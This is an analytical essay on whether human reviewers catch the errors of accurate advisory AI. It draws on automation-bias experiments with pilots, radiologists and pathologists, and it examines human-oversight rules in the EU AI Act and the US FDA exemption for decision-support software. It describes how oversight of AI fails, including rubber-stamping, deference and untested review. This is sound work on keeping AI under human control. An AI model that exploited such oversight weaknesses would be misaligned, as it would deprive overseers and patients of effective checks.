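# Whether human reviewers remain effective final deciders when advisory AI is highly accurate

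## The review step and how it can fail

When a hospital uses AI to read X-rays, the software drafts a report within seconds. A radiologist normally still decides what goes into the patient's record, and can approve, edit or reject the draft. Banks, courts and armies have similar arrangements, and many safety laws depend on them, allowing an AI system to advise as long as a person makes the final decision. That person is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, starting with pilots. More accurate systems have made the question harder, because finding one mistake in a hundred cases is a different task from finding twenty.

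Radiologists in some places already work routinely from AI drafts. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed radiologists in a 12-hospital academic health system who completed 11,980 X-ray reports using AI drafts. The average report took 160 seconds, compared with 189 before. Colleagues then graded a sample of 800 reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Companies want to sell this arrangement more widely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given its Breakthrough designation to Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation can speed up a device's review but does not clear it for sale. A rival, Harrison.ai,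 announced in November that its own product had received the same designation. In its statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company promises that the radiologist will review, edit and approve every report. It also reports that, in its internal tests, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

Software of this kind is an advisory AI, which recommends an answer but has no formal power to decide. The radiologist is the final decider, whose decision takes effect and who may reject the advice. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. A system has a human in the loop if no decision takes effect until a person has approved it. European product-safety law requires human oversight for many high-risk systems.

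### Four links in a correction

Huang and colleagues also tested whether their software could raise an alarm about pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Among 97,651 X-rays, 33 showed a pneumothorax that met the team's criteria for an alarm, and the software missed nine. In eight of those, the radiologist had described the finding as small, suspected or uncertain, while the AI's draft listed no significant pneumothorax.

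Suppose a radiologist receives a draft like that. She has to look at the image itself and not merely proofread the text. She has to notice the faint edge of the lung that the software missed. She then has to overrule the draft, which means backing her own eye against a system that may have been right about the last fifty patients. Finally she has to write down the right finding, and not a fresh mistake. If any of these links fails, an error goes into the record. The chance of a full correction is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the links before it:

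P(correction) = P(looks) × P(notices) × P(overrules) × P(substitutes the right answer)

If the probability of success at each of the four links is 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the product is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A reviewer who is fairly good at every step therefore corrects fewer than half of the errors. If the AI is right on 950 scans out of 1,000, she corrects about 20 of the 50 wrong drafts and leaves about 30 wrong. To correct nine errors in ten, she would need a probability of about 0.974 at every link.

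The links need not be equally strong, and a single weak one can keep the product low even when the others are strong. If three links are at 0.95 and the fourth is at 0.3, the product is 0.26. Perfecting the three strong links would raise it only to 0.30, whereas doubling the weak one would double it. It therefore matters which link is failing, and a rule that only requires a person to be present does not identify it. The kind of decision also matters. With a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer automatically yields the right one, so only the first three links count and the illustrative figure rises to 0.51. A radiology report can be wrong in many more ways, so rejecting a wrong one does not by itself yield the right one.

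Rubber-stamping is a failure at the start of this chain, in which the reviewer approves recommendations without any check that could have led to rejection. The reviewer may have grown bored and inattentive after a long run of correct advice, but the cause may equally be the employer. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to generate lists of potential targets in Gaza. According to the evidence the paper cites, analysts often approved targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes after only a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, their errors count as wrongful use of the system rather than as a bias of the analysts. That seems right. Rubber-stamping describes a missing check, whatever the reason for it, and automation bias is one possible reason.

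### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it, as when a radiologist approves a draft that lists a fracture where the image shows none. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. The overlooked pneumothorax would be an example.

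The idea comes from aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, in which an automatic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with the automatic checklist, 75% shut the engine down, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. In later simulated flights, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, even though they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

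People overlook things without computers too, so it was unclear whether automation caused omission errors. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) supplied the missing comparison. In the experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the other half had only the instruments. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to deal with 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of the same design with matching figures.

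When the aid gave no alert, students using it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, or 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, or 65%, even though the correct reading was on their screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors. Being too impressed by the computer apparently wasn't the reason, since the students followed the aid even though they underrated it. In a questionnaire afterwards, they put its reliability at about 82%, when it had given an alert for 94% of events and 94% of its instructions had been right.

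The same pattern has appeared among physicians who, unlike the students, had no tracking task competing for their attention. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score mammograms for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists were shown suggested scores that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and, less steeply but still substantially, from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment measures how readers respond to a wrong suggestion, but with 12 errors in 40, it cannot be used to estimate how often a good product would mislead them in practice.

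Effort and attitude also affect review outside medicine. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Making a system more accurate can also weaken review. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that higher accuracy strengthens users' trust, and that users who see a system as highly reliable often stop evaluating its output critically.

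Reviewers can also make the opposite error to automation bias, rejecting good advice instead of accepting wrong advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the title phrase for the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that predicts better. Their participants were especially likely to do this after watching the algorithm perform, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. One reviewer could make both errors, for example by deferring to the AI for months and then distrusting all its advice after one memorable mistake.

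### Not looking, and looking but deferring

A reviewer who approves a wrong recommendation may never have checked the evidence against it, or she may have seen that evidence and followed the AI anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. They treat the weak form as close to negligence and the strong form as a surrender of judgment, in which the reviewer gives the AI's judgment more authority than her own. Both forms require that the reviewer could practically have found the contrary evidence, so one who was too overworked to find it shows neither.

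Making the evidence easier to see should help a reviewer who does not look at it, but would do little for one who has looked and still deferred to the AI. Alberdi (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" groups together several mechanisms, and that training, the usual remedy, does not address all of them.

Early evidence suggested that the bias was weak. Skitka gave about 200 students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about a problem such as a failing aircraft engine or an overheating reactor. The students knew both readings and how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the averages in the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. The preference for the computer vanished when people could see both sources, and Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check, rather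 than checked and discounted what they saw. However, a written scenario that states exact reliabilities removes most of what makes deference tempting in real work.

More recent experiments have found that people sometimes assess a case themselves and still defer to the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's. The switch improved the answer 29 times and made a correct answer wrong 38 times. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, players in a game decided whether to cooperate with a partner. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged it. The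 same advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect.

A sceptic could reply that much of this is sensible and not a bias, because a pathologist who is unsure of her own estimate and has seen the AI do well may be right to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the operator feels. They give the hypothetical example of a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy, but defers to the scoring system's high-risk label even though he knows the system has seen few such applicants.

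The example works because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. Where the reviewer has no such reason, the sceptic's argument is stronger. Anyone who defers to a more accurate adviser will sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one, so one such error does not show that the trust was misplaced. Judging that requires counting the gains and losses over many cases. The pathology study found 29 gains and 38 losses, which weighs against deferring, but chance could explain the difference. The cooperation game is stronger evidence because the label alone changed what people did.

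Real reviewers probably use AI both to catch what they missed and as a judgment to defer to. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents revised their mammogram readings after seeing AI output. When they changed the score, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their first judgment. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI.

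### Three measures of success

Whether human review works depends on the standard used, and at least three are reasonable. The reviewer and the AI together should be more accurate than the AI alone, they should do no worse than the reviewer would without the AI, and someone should be able to answer for the decision.

In Skitka's flight simulator study, students with an aid met one accuracy standard by clearly beating unaided students, but they barely met the other, which was to beat the aid alone. Students with the aid handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly and students without it 83.68, while the aid alone was right on 88. Her averages imply that the students correctly handled 5.64 of the 12 events on which the aid failed and mishandled 4.97 of the 88 on which it was right, some of them probably because they responded too slowly. On balance, the students added about two thirds of one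 correct event per hundred.

Most clinical studies compare clinicians using AI only with clinicians working without it. Huang and colleagues compared finished reports from before and after the AI drafts were introduced, but their graders did not score the raw drafts, so we can't tell how much the radiologists' review added. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which AI help raised 40 clinicians' accuracy on knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Automation bias can therefore cause a large share of the remaining errors even when AI help greatly improves accuracy.

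Answerability is a different standard, because a reviewer can meet it without improving any decisions. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes human review as the means by which responsibility for the final reading stays with the radiologist. Responsibility may not make people check, however. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights, it had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful pilots feel accountable. When explaining their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared, so a reviewer's own account of why she approved something is a poor guide to whether she checked it.

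## How EU product-safety law gives a person the final say

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to plan for the reviewer's final say, as a safety feature, before selling the system. This approach comes from product law. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft from the European standards bodies, places the Act within the New Legislative Framework, the common model for EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that model, the manufacturer removes as much risk as it can through design, shows before sale that the product meets the legal requirements, and leaves the user to manage the remaining risk with instructions.

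The AI Act calls the manufacturer the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank. A system can count as high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo an outside assessment under existing EU law, as many medical devices must. It can also count as high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task and does not profile people. The provider itself judges whether this exemption applies.

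### Design first, instructions last

Safety engineers rank risk controls by how little they depend on the user. The maker of a circular saw should first look for a design that cannot cut a hand, then fit a guard over the blade, and only then rely on a warning in the manual. Unlike the warning, the guard protects a tired worker who has never opened the manual.

Article 9(5) of the AI Act, as amended, follows the same order (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act sets no figure. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard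 with its own clause on the "hierarchy of risk control", also sets no figure, but requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and leaves the level to them.

Article 9 does not mention the human reviewer, whose place in the order follows from Article 14, on human oversight. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements, so it is mainly a backstop for risks that design has failed to remove. Under Article 14(3), a provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

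A screen that will not release an X-ray report until the radiologist has opened the image would be a built-in measure, like the guard on a saw. Advice to the hospital on how many scans one radiologist should review in an hour is closer to a warning in the manual. Even the built-in measure is weaker than a real guard, because the radiologist can open the image without examining it. By the logic of product safety, human review is therefore among the less dependable controls, and a provider should not use it to make up for errors that better design could have prevented.

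### What Article 14 requires

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Article 14(4) then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies and malfunctions;
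- (b) remain aware of the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output, which the Act names as automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

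Points (a) and (c) should help a reviewer notice an error, and point (d) gives her the power to overrule the system. Only point (b) addresses her inclination to skip the check or to defer to the system after making it. It mentions reliance on a system's output but not reliance on the absence of an alert, which caused the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator. No point on the list addresses whether her replacement answer is right.

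All five points describe abilities, so a radiologist who could reject any draft but has not rejected one in a year still has the ability in point (d). The list also does not require a human in the loop. If it suits the risk, a system may act first while a person monitors it or can reverse its decisions later.

The exception is Article 14(5), which applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people.

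The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts 40% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept a wrong match only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), but if both defer to the software for the same reason, the figure could stay close to 40%.

The two-person rule also has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception can therefore remove the second reviewer from cases in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

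### The deployer's duty under Article 26

Article 14 applies to providers, who do not employ the reviewers. The matching duty for deployers is in Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

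A reviewer needs authority for the third step in a correction, overruling the AI. A junior clerk who needs a manager's signature for every override has little authority. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to check, but Article 26 sets no minimum time per case or maximum workload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Time may matter more than anything else on the list, because an analyst with a few seconds for each target cannot use her competence or authority.

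Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations. They argue that clinicians cannot oversee or override a system without understanding its limits, so hospitals should start training staff early. The EU has since relaxed the Act's general duty on AI training, set out in Article 4. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The specific duty in Article 26 to choose trained overseers for high-risk systems has not changed.

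### One device on its way to the hospital

Dennstädt and colleagues illustrate a hospital's duties with a hypothetical AI system for breast cancer. Suppose it reads mammograms and recommends which patients to recall for further tests, while a radiologist decides. As a medical device, it must meet both the EU's Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. Before selling the system, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements.

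The manufacturer starts by identifying possible harms. For example, the software might mark a scan with a tumour as clear, and the radiologist might approve the result without looking properly. Article 9 covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management defines as use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour, whether intentional or not. If the instructions tell the radiologist to read every scan herself, approving one without reading it is misuse. A manufacturer would struggle to argue that this misuse is unforeseeable, because researchers have studied automation bias for three decades.

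A manufacturer should therefore treat rubber-stamping as a risk of its own product. However, Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. It may not cover the risk created when a hospital gives its radiologists twice as many scans as they can handle.

Next the manufacturer tests the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and compiles a single technical file for both laws. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the file to include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. The instructions for use must describe those measures and the system's accuracy.

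The file then goes to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess such products. It follows the procedure in medical-device law, and the requirements of Article 14 form part of the assessment. It also examines the manufacturer's quality management system. On human oversight, the assessor would probably see:

- the entry on over-reliance in the risk file, and the manufacturer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable;
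- the design of the screen, including how a radiologist rejects a recommendation;
- the warning about automation bias, the instructions and any training material;
- any tests in which clinicians used the system.

Tests with clinicians would be the most informative item. But most such studies only compare clinicians with and without AI help, and a test like that would not show what share of the software's errors the radiologists caught.

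If the product passes the assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking that allows sale across the EU. All this happens before the hospital has chosen its reviewers or decided how many scans each will handle, so the assessor can judge whether the product makes good oversight possible but cannot know whether it will take place.

Most Annex III systems have no outside assessor. Biometrics is the only Annex III category on the official list of AI systems that notified bodies can seek approval to assess. The provider of a credit-scoring system, for example, checks its own compliance.

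### Later dates, and a separate route for machinery

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They did not amend Article 14 or Article 26.

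Some systems will be exempt from the rules for much longer. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Medical software changes often, so many products will probably lose their exemption early, but the exemption also gives providers a reason to hold back major redesigns.

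For medical devices, the Omnibus keeps the AI Act's oversight requirements and makes them part of the device assessment. However, by 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where providers may apply some of the Act's requirements only in part, because product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. Manufacturers could argue that medical-device law already requires them to reduce errors in use. It is doubtful that this protection is equivalent, since a radiologist who approves a wrong recommendation may have operated the software exactly as its designers intended.

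The AI Act's main regime no longer covers machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect those for high-risk AI, including human oversight, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over includes the whole section containing Article 14 and several provider duties. It omits Article 26, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled machine would apparently have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer with authority, although workplace-safety law may lead to a similar result.

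### Whether anyone must show that reviewers catch errors

The Act does not expressly require a provider or deployer to measure how many of the AI's errors its overseers catch. Article 15 does require the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, so a hospital can learn from the instructions that the breast-cancer software is right on, say, 95% of scans. But no one has to tell the hospital whether a typical radiologist corrects most of the remaining 5% or almost none.

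Articles 9(6) and 9(8) of the Act, read together, arguably require a provider to test human oversight as well as the software. Under Article 9(6), testing must ensure that a high-risk system complies with the requirements in the same section of the Act, including that people can effectively oversee the system. Article 9(8) requires tests against thresholds set in advance. But the provider chooses the metric, so it could test only whether reviewers can find the reject button, rather than how many wrong recommendations they reject.

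Those two metrics roughly match the two options that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes for auditors. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. Or the auditor could require an experiment in which overseers use the system for a set period, perhaps with known errors planted among the cases, while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

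Checklists take little effort, but oversight that does not work may still pass. Experiments test whether oversight works, but they need people trained in research methods, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, since a software update or a change of staff could make the old result obsolete. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. They warn that without concrete standards, providers cannot be sure that they comply, and almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

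Cost is a fair objection to testing every deployment, but a weaker one to testing each product once, with a few dozen of its intended users, before thousands of people rely on their review.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission, once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Standards are formally voluntary, but most providers will have good reason to follow them.

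The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is meant mainly for providers and is not specific to any sector. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the English version on 7 August 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and took public comments until 7 October. In early December it was still a draft, so it gives no presumption of conformity. The standards bodies still have to finish it, and the Commission then has to check it against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

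DIN sells the full draft and publishes its table of contents for free. The contents list three types of oversight: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. Other clauses cover how quickly a person must react, overload, cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible, and the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. For biometric identification, the draft covers technical barriers against unreviewed matches and the independence of reviewers from each other. A clause titled "Limitations on residual risk" appears under the measures that providers leave to deployers, which suggests some limit on how much risk a provider may hand over.

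The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause is the most promising item in the draft because it goes beyond what Article 14 expressly states. The two clauses together take up less than a page, and the headings do not show whether the test must involve real users or what result would count as a failure.

The companion draft on risk management is no stricter. A note in it allows testing in real-world conditions to include a usability study but does not require one.

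### Awareness of a bias, and the word "effective"

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) offers the most detailed legal criticism of these rules. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find little in its drafting history to explain why. An opinion of the European Parliament had referred to experiments and warned that a human in the loop is not always a workable safeguard, but the final recitals contain no such explanation.

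They object first that the Act requires awareness of the bias, not a reduction in it. A provider could read point (b) as a duty to display a notice, and there is reason to doubt that a notice would do much. The students in Skitka's flight simulator followed most of the computer aid's wrong instructions despite a warning that the aid was imperfect. That warning was close to the one in Article 14, but it concerned the machine's mistakes rather than the students' own tendency to defer.

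Laux and Ruschemeier also think it odd to single out one bias. A provider anxious to comply might design its system to make reviewers doubt its output. Reviewers would then reject more good advice, and that mistake also harms the patient or loan applicant. They suggest the choice makes more sense if the legislators valued human autonomy enough to accept some additional human error.

Laux and Ruschemeier's second objection is that only the provider has an express duty about automation bias. The provider controls the software, the screen and the instructions, but fatigue, workload, training and the working environment also affect the bias, and these are largely up to the deployer. They would close this gap through interpretation, arguing that if Article 14 treats the bias as a serious risk, the "competence, training and support" that deployers must ensure under Article 26 should include measures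 against it. This reading is plausible, but a hospital could reply that Article 26 does not mention automation bias and that the legislators could easily have added it.

The third problem is enforcement. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but awareness is a state of mind, which is hard to prove, and a single bad decision is rarely proof of bias. A radiologist who approves a wrong recommendation may have examined the scan carefully and still been mistaken. Proving bias requires evidence from many decisions, or an experiment that recreates the working conditions, which would usually be too expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers were told and whether, according to the time stamps, they had enough time for a real check.

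Sometimes nobody can be certain which recommendations were wrong. In an example from earlier work by Langer and others, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum the provider set as its test of fairness. A reviewer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law would not require her to apply that threshold. If she approves the list, it is hard to tell whether she deferred to the system or reached her own view.

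Laux and Ruschemeier themselves give the best reply to the first objection. They argue that effectiveness is the legal test because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. If nobody checked whether a warning about automation bias worked, the requirement would be meaningless. On this reading, the awareness in point (b) is a means to effective oversight, and a provider would not have complied if its reviewers read the warning but went on approving errors.

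Article 14(2) extends the aim of human oversight to conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a provider may not design only for an ideal reviewer. It has to consider the distracted and trusting people who will actually use the product. A provider therefore can't just argue that the text only requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively. Nor is it enough to say that an attentive radiologist with enough time can catch the errors, and that the hospital is to blame if its radiologists had no time.

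The reply is therefore a sound reading of the law, but the Act sets no threshold for effectiveness, so a court would still have to decide whether a reviewer who catches half of the errors is effective. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it will also have a presumption of conformity, so the short clause on testing for automation bias may then matter more in practice than the word "effective".

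Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty grows stricter as the evidence improves. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management instead ties the "state of the art" to generally accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include the latest research still at an experimental stage. A provider could cite this wording to delay a remedy that has worked in experiments but is not yet common practice.

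## Laws that depend on whether human review is real

EU product-safety law adds human review to products it already regulates. In the United States, a medical program may fall outside device regulation altogether if a doctor can check the reasons for its recommendations herself. Its maker then doesn't need FDA clearance or have a device maker's duties to report malfunctions.

This exemption applies to some clinical decision support software, meaning programs that help clinicians diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress created it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. A program has to meet four criteria:

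1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
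4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently.

The fourth criterion also requires that the maker not intend the professional to "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" when deciding about an individual patient, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

Software that drafts X-ray reports fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however carefully the radiologist reviews its drafts. The exemption matters for software that works from records and text, which now includes many products built on language models.

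### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued interpretations of these criteria in September 2022 and on 6 January 2026, and the two versions treat automation bias differently. In 2022, the FDA discussed it under criterion 3 and said doctors are more likely to over-rely on software when the program offers a single answer instead of several options, or when the decision is urgent. The FDA considered a program with either feature to be a device because it went beyond supporting a doctor.

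Covington reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. They had a point about the wording of criterion 3, which mentions "recommendations" without excluding single or urgent ones.

The 2026 guidance moves the discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions to criterion 4. It fits better there, because a doctor who has to act within minutes may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device, but now because it fails criterion 4.

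The FDA has relaxed its position on programs that give a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. This enforcement discretion does not change the program's legal status, and the agency can withdraw it. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* notes that the guidance as a whole is non-binding.

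The relaxation makes sense when a patient can safely take only one drug, because a program required to list three would have to add bad choices, and a doctor gains nothing by rejecting those. But the program itself usually determines that only one option is appropriate. If it wrongly excludes a better drug, the doctor sees one confident answer and isn't shown the alternative.

The FDA did not ask for public comment before issuing the revised guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call that unusual for changes of this size. They also report that Commissioner Makary presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, although the guidance never specifically mentions AI.

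### An antibiotic recommender, criterion by criterion

Suppose a company sells a program that recommends antibiotics for bladder infections. The program reads the patient's age, allergies, kidney function and laboratory report, and compares them with published treatment guidelines.

The program passes criterion 1 because it reads the laboratory's reported result, not the raw signal from the laboratory's instrument. An added feature that analysed ultrasound images of the kidneys would fail this criterion. The program easily meets criterion 2 because patient records and guidelines are both medical information.

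Criterion 3 requires that the user be a professional. A version for patients would fail, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. CITI Program, a training organisation, summarises the criterion as a requirement that software support the clinician's decision, not drive it. In 2022, a version that listed three suitable drugs would have passed, but one that named a single drug would have failed. Today the FDA would not act against the single-drug version if allergies, kidney function and bacterial resistance ruled out every other drug.

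To meet criterion 4, the company shows the doctor which guideline the program applied, which patient data it used, what data were missing and how well it performed in testing. The patient is uncomfortable but stable, so the doctor has a few minutes to read this. The program passes, and the company can sell it without FDA clearance. The same program would fail if the company marketed it for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs immediate treatment.

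Suppose a nurse recorded the patient's penicillin allergy in a free-text note that the program did not read. The screen shows "no known allergies" and the program recommends a penicillin. The doctor could catch this by opening the note or asking the patient. If she does neither, the patient may have a serious reaction, but the program was still correctly exempt because Criterion 4 concerns what the company intended the doctor to be able to do.

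### Being able to check is weak evidence of checking

The experiments on automation bias give little reason to assume that a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation will do so. Students in Skitka's flight simulator could check the computer's instructions against the display, but they still failed to catch most of the wrong ones.

A language model can also give fluent reasons for its recommendation, but they may not describe what led to it. A doctor can usefully review those reasons as an argument for the answer, but she may learn little from them about where the model is likely to go wrong. Links to the patient's data and the guideline would give her something she can verify.

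A defender of the exemption could say that it only sorts products into categories, and that a company needs to know its product's category before any doctor uses it. Regulators also don't test whether doctors read the footnotes in a textbook. Medical licensing and the threat of malpractice suits are supposed to deal with careless prescribing.

This is a reasonable defence for software that resembles a textbook. It is weaker for software that recommends a drug for a particular patient, because the doctor can act on the recommendation without reading anything else. Her review may also be the only outside check, because the FDA does not examine exempt software. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must at least test its accuracy and reduce its risks, which gives some protection if a radiologist approves a wrong recommendation. The American rule therefore relies more heavily on the reviewer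 than Article 14 of the AI Act does, and it requires no evidence that she catches errors.

### AI advice inside the regulator

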